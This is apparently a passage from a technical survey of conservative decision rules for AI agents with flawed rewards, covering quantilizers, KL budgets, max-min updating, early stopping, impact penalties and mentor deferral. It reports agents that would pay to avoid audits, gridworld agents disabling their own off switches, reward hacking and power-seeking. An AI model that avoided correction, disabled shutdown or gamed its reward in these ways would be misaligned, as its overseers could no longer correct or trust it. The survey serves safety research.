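Suppose one policy collects its reward evenly from eight states and another from two others, and one of the ten states is corrupt. The agent follows the first policy 80 percent of the time and the second 20 percent. If the corrupt state is among the eight, the first policy loses an eighth of its reward. If it is one of the two, the second policy loses half. The average loss is 10 percent in both cases, so an opponent gains nothing by choosing which state to corrupt.

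The guarantee weakens when the agent spends most of its time travelling between rewarding states. The method is also impractical, as the paper acknowledges, because the agent must estimate the value of every policy. Even the paper's small test board, with 25 tiles and five possible moves, has about 3 × 10¹⁷ policies that always make the same move on the same tile.

The paper's grid experiments used the simple version and only partly fit the theory. With four goal tiles, the quantilizing agents averaged a true reward of 0.67 to 0.77. With one goal tile, the average ranged from 0.38 at δ = 0.2 to 0.05 at δ = 0.8. At all three thresholds tested, the list held the same two tiles, the goal and the corrupt tile. Choosing evenly between them would average about 0.45, so the agents apparently did not choose evenly.

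### Spending a KL budget

The KL divergence between two policies over a sequence is the sum of their divergences at each step, averaged over the situations that the new policy reaches. Ten choices by the 0.1-quantilizer therefore give a divergence of 10 × 2.3 = 23 nats, which is the natural logarithm of 10¹⁰.

A total budget lets the agent choose when to use it. Suppose the power-grid agent has 6.9 nats for 100 choices, an average of 0.069 per choice. It can imitate the reference policy 99 times, which uses none of the budget, and then take the extreme plan with certainty at the moment it considers best.

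If the timing doesn't matter, the agent needs even less, because it can act like the reference policy and raise the probability of the extreme plan only if the end is near and no such plan has occurred.

| Number of choices | Chance that the reference policy takes the extreme plan at least once | Nats needed to make this certain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 6.9 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 4.6 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.4 |
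| 1,000 | 63% | 0.5 |

A budget that rules out a disaster in a short task may therefore permit it in a long one, even if the budget doesn't increase with the task's length.

A separate limit at every step would prevent the sudden move. If the agent gets 0.069 nats for each choice and can't save any for later, it can take the extreme plan with a probability of at most 2.9 percent at each choice. Over 100 choices, it could still have a 95 percent chance of taking the plan at least once. Designers who are worried about both a single decisive act and a slow accumulation of risk need a limit on each step and a limit on the total.

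### A max-min agent that changes its plan

Max-min rules have another difficulty over time, because the worst case can change when the agent learns something. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) illustrates this with a version of Ellsberg's experiment. An urn holds 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the rest are red or yellow. The agent thinks between 30 and 50 are red. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent whether it is yellow. If it is, the agent wins a prize, say $100. If not, the agent bets on black or red and wins $100 if the bet is correct.

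Beforehand, the agent prefers the plan to bet on red. That plan wins if the ball is red or yellow, and exactly 80 of the 120 balls are, so it is worth $66.67. The plan to bet on black wins if the ball is black or yellow. There may be only 30 yellow balls, so its worst-case value is 70/120 of $100, or $58.33.

Now the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow, so it must be one of the 40 black balls or the 30 to 50 red ones. A bet on black wins at least 40/90 of the time (44.4 percent) and a bet on red at least 30/70 of the time (42.9 percent), so the agent switches to black.

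Yellow and red hedged each other in the original plan, since fewer balls of one colour meant more of the other. Once yellow is ruled out, the hedge no longer counts, and the agent worries only that there are few red balls.

An agent that foresees the switch expects to end up with a plan worth $58.33. If nobody told it about yellow, it would stick with red, which is worth $66.67. It would therefore pay up to $8.33 to avoid being told. An averaging agent never has a reason to do this, because it can always ignore information that doesn't help.

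The same thing can happen with uncertain rewards. The three colours can stand for three candidate true rewards, and the two bets for plans that succeed under different pairs of them. This max-min agent would assign negative value to an audit that could rule out the third candidate, which is undesirable in a system that people want to keep correcting.

### Rectangular sets

*Recursive multiple-priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2003) identifies the ambiguity sets that avoid such reversals, which are called rectangular. A set is rectangular if it can be built by listing the possible probabilities for the next piece of news, listing the possible probabilities after each piece of news, and allowing every combination. For an agent that satisfies Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms at every date, Epstein and Schneider prove that preferences are consistent over time exactly when the agent's set is rectangular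 and the agent updates each model in it by Bayes' rule. The agent can then work backwards from the last choice, as in ordinary dynamic programming.

The urn's set isn't rectangular. The chance of yellow ranges from 30/120 to 50/120, and the share of black among the other balls ranges from 4/9 to 4/7, but a low chance of yellow always goes with a low share of black.

Allowing every combination makes the set rectangular. The worst case for the red plan then has 30 yellow balls and a black share of 4/7 among the other 90, so the plan is worth $57.14. The black plan is still worth $58.33, so the agent chooses black from the start and never changes its mind. The agent is now consistent because its set includes a model with about 51 black balls, although it knows there are 40.

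Epstein and Schneider find the same problem in a similar urn and conclude that dynamic consistency is questionable in some settings. They defend it where people naturally describe their uncertainty one step at a time, for example when a quantity goes up or down each day with a 45 to 55 percent chance of going up. They also distinguish the models an agent considers possible from the larger set of models it uses to make choices.

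Whether a set is rectangular depends on the order in which the agent learns things. If the agent first learned whether the ball was black, the urn's original set would already be rectangular. To use this repair, designers have to know which audits will happen and in what order.

### Keeping the original plan

Hanany and Klibanoff keep the original set and change how the agent updates it. After learning that the ball isn't yellow, the agent updates only a subset of its models, chosen so that its earlier plan stays optimal. In the example, it keeps those in which black makes up between 4/9 and 1/2 of the remaining balls, so it still prefers red.

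The agent's new beliefs then depend on what it had planned. If yellow had paid nothing, the agent would have planned to bet on black, and after the same news it would keep shares between one half and 4/7. A belief of exactly one half would preserve the original plan in both cases, but if the agent could also take a sure $52.78 whenever the ball isn't yellow, no single belief would preserve both plans. The infra-Bayesian update has a similar purpose.

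*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2014) shows that for some sets of models and some decisions, the best max-min rule is to ignore the new information. In the urn example, an agent that committed to ignoring the news would bet on red and keep its $66.67, so it would have no reason to pay anyone to withhold the news.

Rectangularity is also unnecessary for some decisions. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (2014) gives an example with a fair coin and a second quantity that is always 0 under one model and always 1 under another. In both models, the coin is irrelevant to the second quantity. A rectangular set would have to include models in which the second quantity depends on the coin. But a max-min agent with just the two original models makes the same choice before and after seeing how the coin lands, as long as its loss depends only on its action and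 the second quantity.

Hill (2020) argues that the standard treatments formalize dynamic consistency incorrectly and that a better formalization removes the conflict with ambiguity aversion.

### When enlarging the set removes every limit

Constraint preferences work less well under the rectangular repair, because their KL budget η covers the whole future. By the addition rule for KL divergence, the opponent's distortion after a piece of news counts toward the budget only in proportion to the probability of that news. The opponent can therefore make the news very unlikely, and distorting what follows then uses almost none of the budget.

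Hansen and Sargent (2022), in *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification*, calculate that the rectangular set places no limit on the KL divergence after a piece of news if the reference model gave that news a probability below 1 − exp(−η). With the earlier budget of η = 0.0207 nats, this applies to any news with a probability below about 2 percent.

Suppose the reference model gives the good plan a one in a million chance of losing 1,000 points. In a single choice, an opponent with a budget of 0.0207 nats can raise that chance to about 0.3 percent, which lowers the plan's value by about 3 points. But after an alarm that had a 1 percent chance of going off, the opponent can make the loss practically certain, even if the alarm has nothing to do with the plan. The plan is then worth about −1,000 points. An agent in this position refuses any plan that could conceivably end in disaster,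 and that may be every plan it has.

When time is continuous, the enlarged set includes every model in which the same events are possible over finite periods as in the reference model. Hansen and colleagues call the enlargement "immense". The agent gets a similar result if it keeps the original set and solves the problem again later, because the opponent can then reassign the probabilities of events that have already happened.

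### Committing to the remaining budget

Hansen and colleagues avoid this by having the agent track how much of the opponent's budget is left. At each step, the opponent spends part of the budget on the next event and divides the rest among the possible outcomes. Once an outcome occurs, the opponent has only the share set aside for that outcome.

Suppose tomorrow is equally likely to be good or bad under the reference model, and the opponent has 0.1 nats. Raising the probability of a bad day to 60 percent uses 0.02 nats. The other 0.08 can all go to the bad day, which now has a probability of 0.6, so the distortion there can be 0.08/0.6, or about 0.13 nats. If the bad day comes, the agent prepares for a distortion of at most 0.13 nats, so it has no reason to depart from its original plan.

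Epstein and Schneider object that the agent's later preferences depend on events that never happened. In their example, a saver can reach the same date in two cases with the same wealth and the same future prices, yet choose differently. The cases differ only in what prices would have been in an event that did not occur, and that difference changed how the opponent divided its budget.

In *Time Inconsistency of Robust Control?*, Hansen and Sargent (2001) accept that this requires a commitment, which they don't find implausible. They see little appeal in letting the agent worry again about the probabilities of events that have already happened. They add that a rectangular set needs a commitment too, since somebody has to fix the limits for every period in advance. Neither theory, they say, includes a reason for the agent to keep its commitment.

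The commitment seems less of a problem for an AI agent than for an economic theory of people. Designers can store the remaining budget in the agent's memory. But they must then check that the stored number is right, because two agents in the same situation may behave differently if their stored budgets differ.

### Working backwards with a price

Multiplier preferences don't need this extra number. Leaving out discounting, the agent can compute its value at each date from the next:

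Wₜ = uₜ − θ log Eₜ[exp(−Wₜ₊₁/θ)],

where uₜ is the current reward and Eₜ the average under the reference model, given what the agent knows. Dividing by −θ and taking exponentials turns each step into a plain average, and an average of averages is the overall average. Working backwards therefore gives the same answer as a single calculation at the start, and the agent keeps to its plan.

In the urn example, a multiplier agent whose reference model has 40 balls of each colour ignores the payoff on yellow when it compares bets on the other two colours, so the news can't reverse its choice. For the same reason, it doesn't favour the red plan for having a known chance of two thirds.

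Like Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues' rule, Hansen and Sargent's 2022 proposal penalizes models by their KL divergence from a list of models, but it makes the list a rectangular set. The set stays small enough for the agent to check whether its worst-case model is plausible, because using a penalty avoids enlarging it immensely.

A recursive penalty works only if the agent counts the risks it has already taken. At θ = 10, the multiplier agent's best policy for a single choice took the extreme plan about 12 percent of the time. If the agent makes ten choices and solves each as a separate problem, it has about a 74 percent chance of taking that plan at least once. But the same hidden flaw affects all ten choices. If the agent adds up its exposure to the flaw and applies the penalty to the total, it takes the extreme plan only about 1.2 percent of the time at each step, and the chance of taking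 it at least once falls to about 12 percent.

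## Impact penalties, early stopping and handing decisions to a human

Most of the rules so far change the score the agent maximizes or limit how far its policy may move from a trusted one. Designers can also stop the optimization partway, penalize side effects, let the agent hand hard choices to a person, or give it a target to reach instead of a score to maximize. Some of these proposals are max-min rules in another form, but they guard against quite different errors.

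### Stopping at a safe angle

When an agent trains on a flawed proxy, the true reward often rises at first and then falls. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this geometrically. A policy's average reward is a linear function of its occupancy measure, so each reward function is a direction in the space of occupancy measures. The possible policies fill a solid with flat faces in that space. The angle between two reward functions, ignoring anything that no policy can affect, measures how much they disagree. They rank all policies the same way at 0° and in opposite orders at 180°.

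An agent that takes the steepest route up the proxy starts by moving straight in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90°, this also raises the true reward. When the agent reaches a face of the solid, it has to slide along that face in whatever direction still raises the proxy, and this may lower the true reward.

Suppose the extreme plan in the power-grid example has a hidden cost of 7 instead of 60, so the true rewards are 1 for routine maintenance, 4 for the good plan and 3 for the extreme plan. The angle between proxy and true reward is then 60°. An agent that starts by choosing evenly among the plans has an average true reward of 2.67. Following the steepest increase in the proxy, it first reaches a policy that chooses the good plan 25 percent of the time, the extreme plan 75 percent and routine maintenance never, which raises its true reward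 to 3.25. From there it can raise the proxy only by replacing the good plan with the extreme one, which lowers the true reward to 3.

To avoid the second stage, the designers need an upper limit θ on the angle. Before each step, the agent divides the gain in proxy reward by the distance it would move, and it stops when this rate drops below sin θ times the rate at which the proxy rises in its own direction. Karwowski and colleagues prove that above this threshold no reward within θ of the proxy can fall, and that below it at least one does. In the example, the rate drops to 0.65 of its initial value at the turn. An agent with a limit of 60° stops there because sin 60° is 0.87, but it would continue if the limit were below about 41°.

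If the rate only falls during training, as it does on the steepest route, early stopping is a max-min rule. Among the policies that training passes through, it picks the one with the best worst case over all rewards of a given size within the angle θ. The paper also gives an objective for finding the best policy overall, which adds movement in the proxy's direction and subtracts tan θ times any sideways movement. Liu, Sun and Zheng's objective for correlated proxies has the same form, with the correlation r in place of cos θ.

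The correlation weights errors on each action by how often the reference policy takes it, while the angle weights all actions equally. With the feared hidden cost of 60, the correlation is 0.21, which corresponds to an angle of 78°, but the unweighted angle is 158°. The angle does not understate a large error on a rare action, but one such error can make the rule useless, because once θ reaches 90°, no step is safe for every reward in the set and the agent has to stay where it started.

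### How much reward early stopping loses

Karwowski and colleagues tested the stopping rule in small gridworlds, random decision problems and tree-shaped ones, with many pairs of true and proxy rewards. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of their experiments. The rule prevented the fall every time, but on average it gave up 10 to 44 percent of the reward, depending on the type and size of the environment. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

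These tests gave the algorithm the correct angle. If the designers set the limit too low, the result can be as bad as plain maximization in the worst case. They could estimate the angle by having experts score some behaviour. The agent also has to estimate occupancy measures, which takes a lot of computation and gives noisy results in large environments.

Developers of language models use warning signs instead of angles to decide when to stop training. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), a detector of reward hacking determined when to stop training Llama2-7B. GPT-4 judged the resulting model better than one trained with the same standard reward model and a KL penalty. *EvalStop* (2026) stops runs when scores on separate evaluations indicate over-optimization. In simulations that mixed healthy and reward-hacking runs, 98 percent of its alarms were correct, and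 it raised false alarms on 1.5 percent of healthy runs. It has not been tested on records of real training. Neither method has a guarantee like the one for angles, and both depend on the detector or the evaluations detecting what the reward model misses. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* adds that reducing optimization pressure doesn't repair an unreliable reward, and recommends combining limits on the policy with changes to the reward.

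### Preserving the ability to do other things

Early stopping treats all movement in the proxy's direction alike, whether it repairs a power line or destroys one. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is instead based on an action's effects on the world. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) reason that serious damage usually makes many goals harder to achieve. A factory robot that breaks expensive equipment interferes with nearly everything its owners might want next, including what they actually wanted from the robot.

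The designers choose some auxiliary rewards, which can be random. For each one, let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most the agent could achieve on auxiliary reward i if it took action a in state s and then devoted itself to that reward. Let ∅ be a baseline action, usually doing nothing. The agent maximizes

R(s, a) − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

Suppose the power-grid agent has two auxiliary goals, supplying a hospital and restarting quickly after a storm, and could achieve 10 on each after routine maintenance, its baseline. The good plan raises the restart figure to 11, a total change of 1 out of 20. The extreme plan would wreck equipment and lower both figures to 2, a change of 16 out of 20. At λ = 10, routine maintenance scores 1, the good plan 3.5 and the extreme plan 2, so the agent takes the good plan. It would make the same choice for any λ between 8 and 60.

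An impact penalty can discourage damage that the reward omits, but only if the agent can predict that damage. The penalty is zero if the agent's model of the grid leaves out the damage or if the damage affects none of the auxiliary goals.

The formula penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. This can discourage useful improvements, but it gives the agent a reason to accept shutdown. An agent that is switched off can achieve nothing, so avoiding a shutdown that would otherwise happen greatly increases what it can achieve. A penalty on losses alone would not count that increase.

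### The choice of baseline

An impact penalty that measures change from the starting state also penalizes the agent for changes that would have happened anyway, so the agent has a reason to prevent them. Measuring change from a world in which the agent had never acted creates a different problem. A robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt might collect its reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken without the robot and the penalty therefore counts an intact vase as a change. Turner and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that moment.

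The AUP paper tested these choices in five small gridworlds. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its own off switch, putting a vase back on the conveyor belt after rescuing it, and blocking a pallet on its way to someone. A standard learning agent failed the first three. The full version of AUP, which planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model, passed all five. The agent blocked the pallet when the baseline was the starting state, and put the vase back when the baseline was permanent inaction. The version that penalized only losses disabled the off switch.

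A version without a planning model also disabled the switch. It compared disabling the switch with idling only one step ahead, and after one idle step it could still disable the switch in time. With the paper's discount factor of 0.996 and an auxiliary reward of 1 for each step spent switched on, the measured change was 1, instead of the 250 that would have resulted from shutdown. An agent that causes slow damage can escape the penalty in the same way.

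In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) moved to SafeLife, a game with billions of states based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die. The agent earned points for creating or removing certain cells. Its reward ignored disturbances to green cells, which counted as side effects. A single auxiliary reward, which a network learned from random exploration, was enough to reduce these side effects.

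| Task | Side effects compared with ordinary PPO | Reward compared with ordinary PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Adding cells, easy version | 28% | Higher |
| Removing cells | About 75% | Similar |
| Adding cells among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Adding cells with random growth | 39% | 111% |

Raising the penalty weight λ too far made the agent stop moving. Using more auxiliary rewards did not bring the improvement expected from the gridworld results. The penalty also does nothing to prevent mistakes while the agent is still learning.

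### An average in the theory, a worst case in the formula

The best-developed justification for this kind of penalty uses averaging. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, consider an agent that has a prior over true rewards and will learn the right one later, with probability p at each step. Until then, the best it can do is maximize

average reward − (p / (1 − p)) × (average future value after inaction − average future value now),

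where each future value assumes that the agent knows the true reward and acts optimally. The weight on keeping options open is 0.11 when p is 0.1 and 1 when p is 0.5. If no correction will ever come, the weight is zero and the agent simply maximizes the average reward, like the fully updated agent discussed earlier.

This derivation supports a penalty for losing options but not AUP's penalty for gaining them. The second term becomes a bonus when the agent increases its future abilities. Turner and colleagues warn that such an agent might prevent people from correcting it, which their model leaves out by assuming that the correction always arrives.

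AUP's absolute values have a max-min interpretation. For any change x, −λ|x| is the lowest value of cx when c can be anything between −λ and λ. The penalty therefore protects against an opponent who can secretly add or subtract reward, at a rate of at most λ, for every change in the agent's abilities. Whatever the opponent chooses, the proxy is exactly right about actions that leave those abilities unchanged.

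### Impact penalties for language-model agents

Nobody can compute the Q-values above for a language model in an open-ended setting. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces them with scores from several overseers, such as smaller language models that each check for one kind of problem. An action's penalty is the sum of the differences between its scores and those of a safe baseline action.

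Overman and Bayati also tune the weight λ while the agent works. After each action, the agent observes a loss between 0 and 1, and λ changes by a step size times (loss − α), where α is a target loss. If the target and step size are both 0.1, an action with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.09 and an action with no loss lowers it by 0.01, so λ stays steady overall when one action in ten has a loss of 1 and the rest have none. They prove that the long-run average loss is at most α, even if an adversary chooses the situations. The proof assumes that the baseline action never causes a loss and that the overseers score every other action at least slightly differently from it.

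They tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures with moral choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 watched for harm, dishonesty and similar problems. The table gives averages over ten runs of one game.

| Rule | Violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the safest action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
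| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

At the 15 percent target, the penalty cut violations by about two fifths without reducing the reward. Violation rates also stayed close to their targets in a coding test where weak overseers reviewed a stronger model instructed to misbehave. But the method requires a loss signal after each action. In the games, a separate copy of Sonnet supplied that signal, so any violation that copy missed would not raise λ.

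A limit on the average rate is also the wrong kind of guarantee for the power grid. The agent could meet a 1 percent target and still choose a plan worth −50 once in every hundred decisions. Overman and Bayati say the method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes and recommend separate monitoring for them.

### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent to avoid disasters that have never happened before. It assigns probabilities to a very large collection of world-models that predict observations and rewards, and updates them by Bayes' rule. It then takes the most probable models until their total probability exceeds a threshold β, and chooses the policy whose worst case across those models is best.

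This is a max-min rule whose ambiguity set comes from the agent's beliefs. If an agent assigns a credence of 0.05 to the feared flaw and β = 0.9, it considers only the model in which the proxy is sound, so it takes the extreme plan. Raising β to 0.99 makes it also consider the model with the flaw, so it takes the good plan.

Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it has a mentor, a person or trusted policy that can choose an action for it. At each step, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs and uses them to calculate the value the mentor would achieve. It defers if the mentor's value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero, the lowest possible.

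Cohen and Hutter prove three main results, provided that the true world and the true mentor are among the agent's models.

- In the long run, the agent's policy does at least as well as the mentor's.
- The probability of deferring falls to zero.
- For any event that a program can recognize within set limits of time and memory, a high enough β makes it very likely that the agent never causes the event for the first time.

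The third result follows from a model that agrees with the true one until the event occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. Past data fit both models equally well, so the agent's belief in this model stays the same relative to its belief in the true one. If β is high enough to include this model, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent chooses something else or defers. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues later used a similar construction to argue against KL penalties.

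The designers don't have to describe the disaster or recognize it in time, but they may need a β extremely close to 1. The chance of failure is at most (1 − β) divided by the prior probability of the zero-reward model. If that probability is one in 100,000, keeping the chance of failure below 1 percent requires a β of 0.9999999. A long initial period in which the mentor makes every choice would help, because it raises the probability of the true model and its variants.

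### What the mentor must supply

The mentor has to act safely but doesn't need to spot danger in the agent's plans. This is an advantage over a supervisor with a veto, who may not recognize a harmful plan they would never have thought of.

But the mentor must avoid the disaster completely. The reference policy in the power-grid example takes the extreme plan once in a thousand choices, and a quantilizer can tolerate that. For Cohen and Hutter's agent, the plan stops being unprecedented as soon as the mentor tries it. If the agent then observes a proxy reward of 10 and no sign of the hidden harm, that guarantee no longer prevents it from taking the plan regularly. Cohen and Hutter show in a simple case that the agent doesn't match the mentor's frequencies. When the mentor tosses a fair coin and heads gives more reward than tails, the agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time,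 whatever β is.

The agent can also be computed only with very simple collections of models, and the proofs don't establish how soon it catches up with the mentor. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) points out another weakness in earlier performance guarantees of this kind. These guarantees compare the agent with the mentor from wherever the agent has ended up, so an agent that has already caused irreparable damage can count as successful if the mentor could do no better from there.

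Plaut and colleagues compare an agent with its mentor when both start from the same point. The agent asks the mentor what to do whenever its situation is unlike those it has asked about before, and otherwise relies on what it learned in similar situations. They prove that the agent's average shortfall per step relative to the mentor and its rate of asking both go to zero, even when some mistakes are permanent and the number of possible situations is infinite. The agent learns from the mentor's actions instead of a reward signal, so a flawed proxy reward can't mislead it. But it needs a reliable measure of similarity, since two situations that look alike may call for opposite actions.

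Learning can also be very slow. The bound on the total shortfall after T steps grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Reducing the bound on the average shortfall per step to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many steps if n is 1, and 10²² times as many if n is 10.

Language-model agents have trouble judging when to hand over a decision. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), none of the trained variants learned to ask when it was unclear which contact the user meant. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) found the opposite error in agents instructed to put caution first, which held back far too often. Neither experiment tested an agent that compares its worst-case value with a mentor's.

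### Aiming for enough

The economist Herbert Simon introduced satisficing, the idea behind quantilizers. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) stresses that satisficing is more than a way to approximate maximizing with less computation, because the agent's behaviour changes once it reaches its target. The paper's agent explores rarely tried actions while none meets its target, and sticks with a satisfactory action once it finds one.

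With a target of 4, the power-grid agent accepts both the good plan and the extreme plan. If it picks between them at random, its average true reward is −23 when the flaw is real. A target of 8 is worse, because only the extreme plan reaches it. Satisficing therefore helps only if safe actions can meet the target and something makes the agent prefer them.

This is because satisficing protects against only some errors in the objective. It amounts to maximizing a score capped at the target, which is also the max-min choice if the true reward of any plan scoring above the cap might be as low as the cap but no lower. The agent therefore allows for the possibility that a plan with an extreme score is no better than one that just meets the target, but not that it is disastrous.

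Satisficers, like maximizers, can tend to seek power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) proves that both kinds of agent tend to choose options that keep more outcomes available. In one example, three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and the agent picks at random among those worth at least 3. One option leads to two of the outcomes and the other to the third. In two of the six possible orders, the agent is certain to choose the option with two outcomes. In the other four, it could choose either option.

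### Aspirations with room for other criteria

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) gives the agent an upper limit as well as a lower one, and lets it track several quantities at once. The agent's instruction, called an aspiration, is a convex set of acceptable average totals for those quantities. For example, the agent might be told to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each.

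At each step, the agent may choose one action freely. If that action would push the expected totals outside the set, the agent chooses randomly between it and others that pull the totals back, giving the free choice as much probability as it can. It then works out a new aspiration for the next state. Dima and colleagues prove that the expected totals end up in the original set whenever this is possible. The algorithm needs an accurate model of a finite world in which no state recurs.

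The agent can use safety criteria to make its free choices, favouring actions that have predictable results, stay close to a default policy, or avoid states from which it could throw the world into disorder. The paper advises against optimizing these criteria fully, since that would lead to extreme choices again.

The result depends heavily on which criteria the designers pick. Suppose the power-grid agent must average a proxy reward of exactly 4. It can always take the good plan, or it can take the extreme plan a third of the time and do routine maintenance otherwise. The second policy averages −16 if the flaw is real. If the designers prefer low variance, the agent will always take the good plan, because its score never varies. Minimizing KL divergence from the reference policy instead produces a policy that averages 4 but takes the extreme plan 21 percent of the time.

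An aspiration can also limit the probability of particular events, such as a blackout at a hospital, but only if the designers name those events in advance. The target set describes what people asked for, not which true rewards are possible, so the rule can't be read as maximizing the worst-case reward across those possibilities unless the designers add that aim through the safety criteria. The evidence for the rule so far consists of proofs and small numerical experiments, including preliminary ones in which an agent learned to meet a target for a single quantity.
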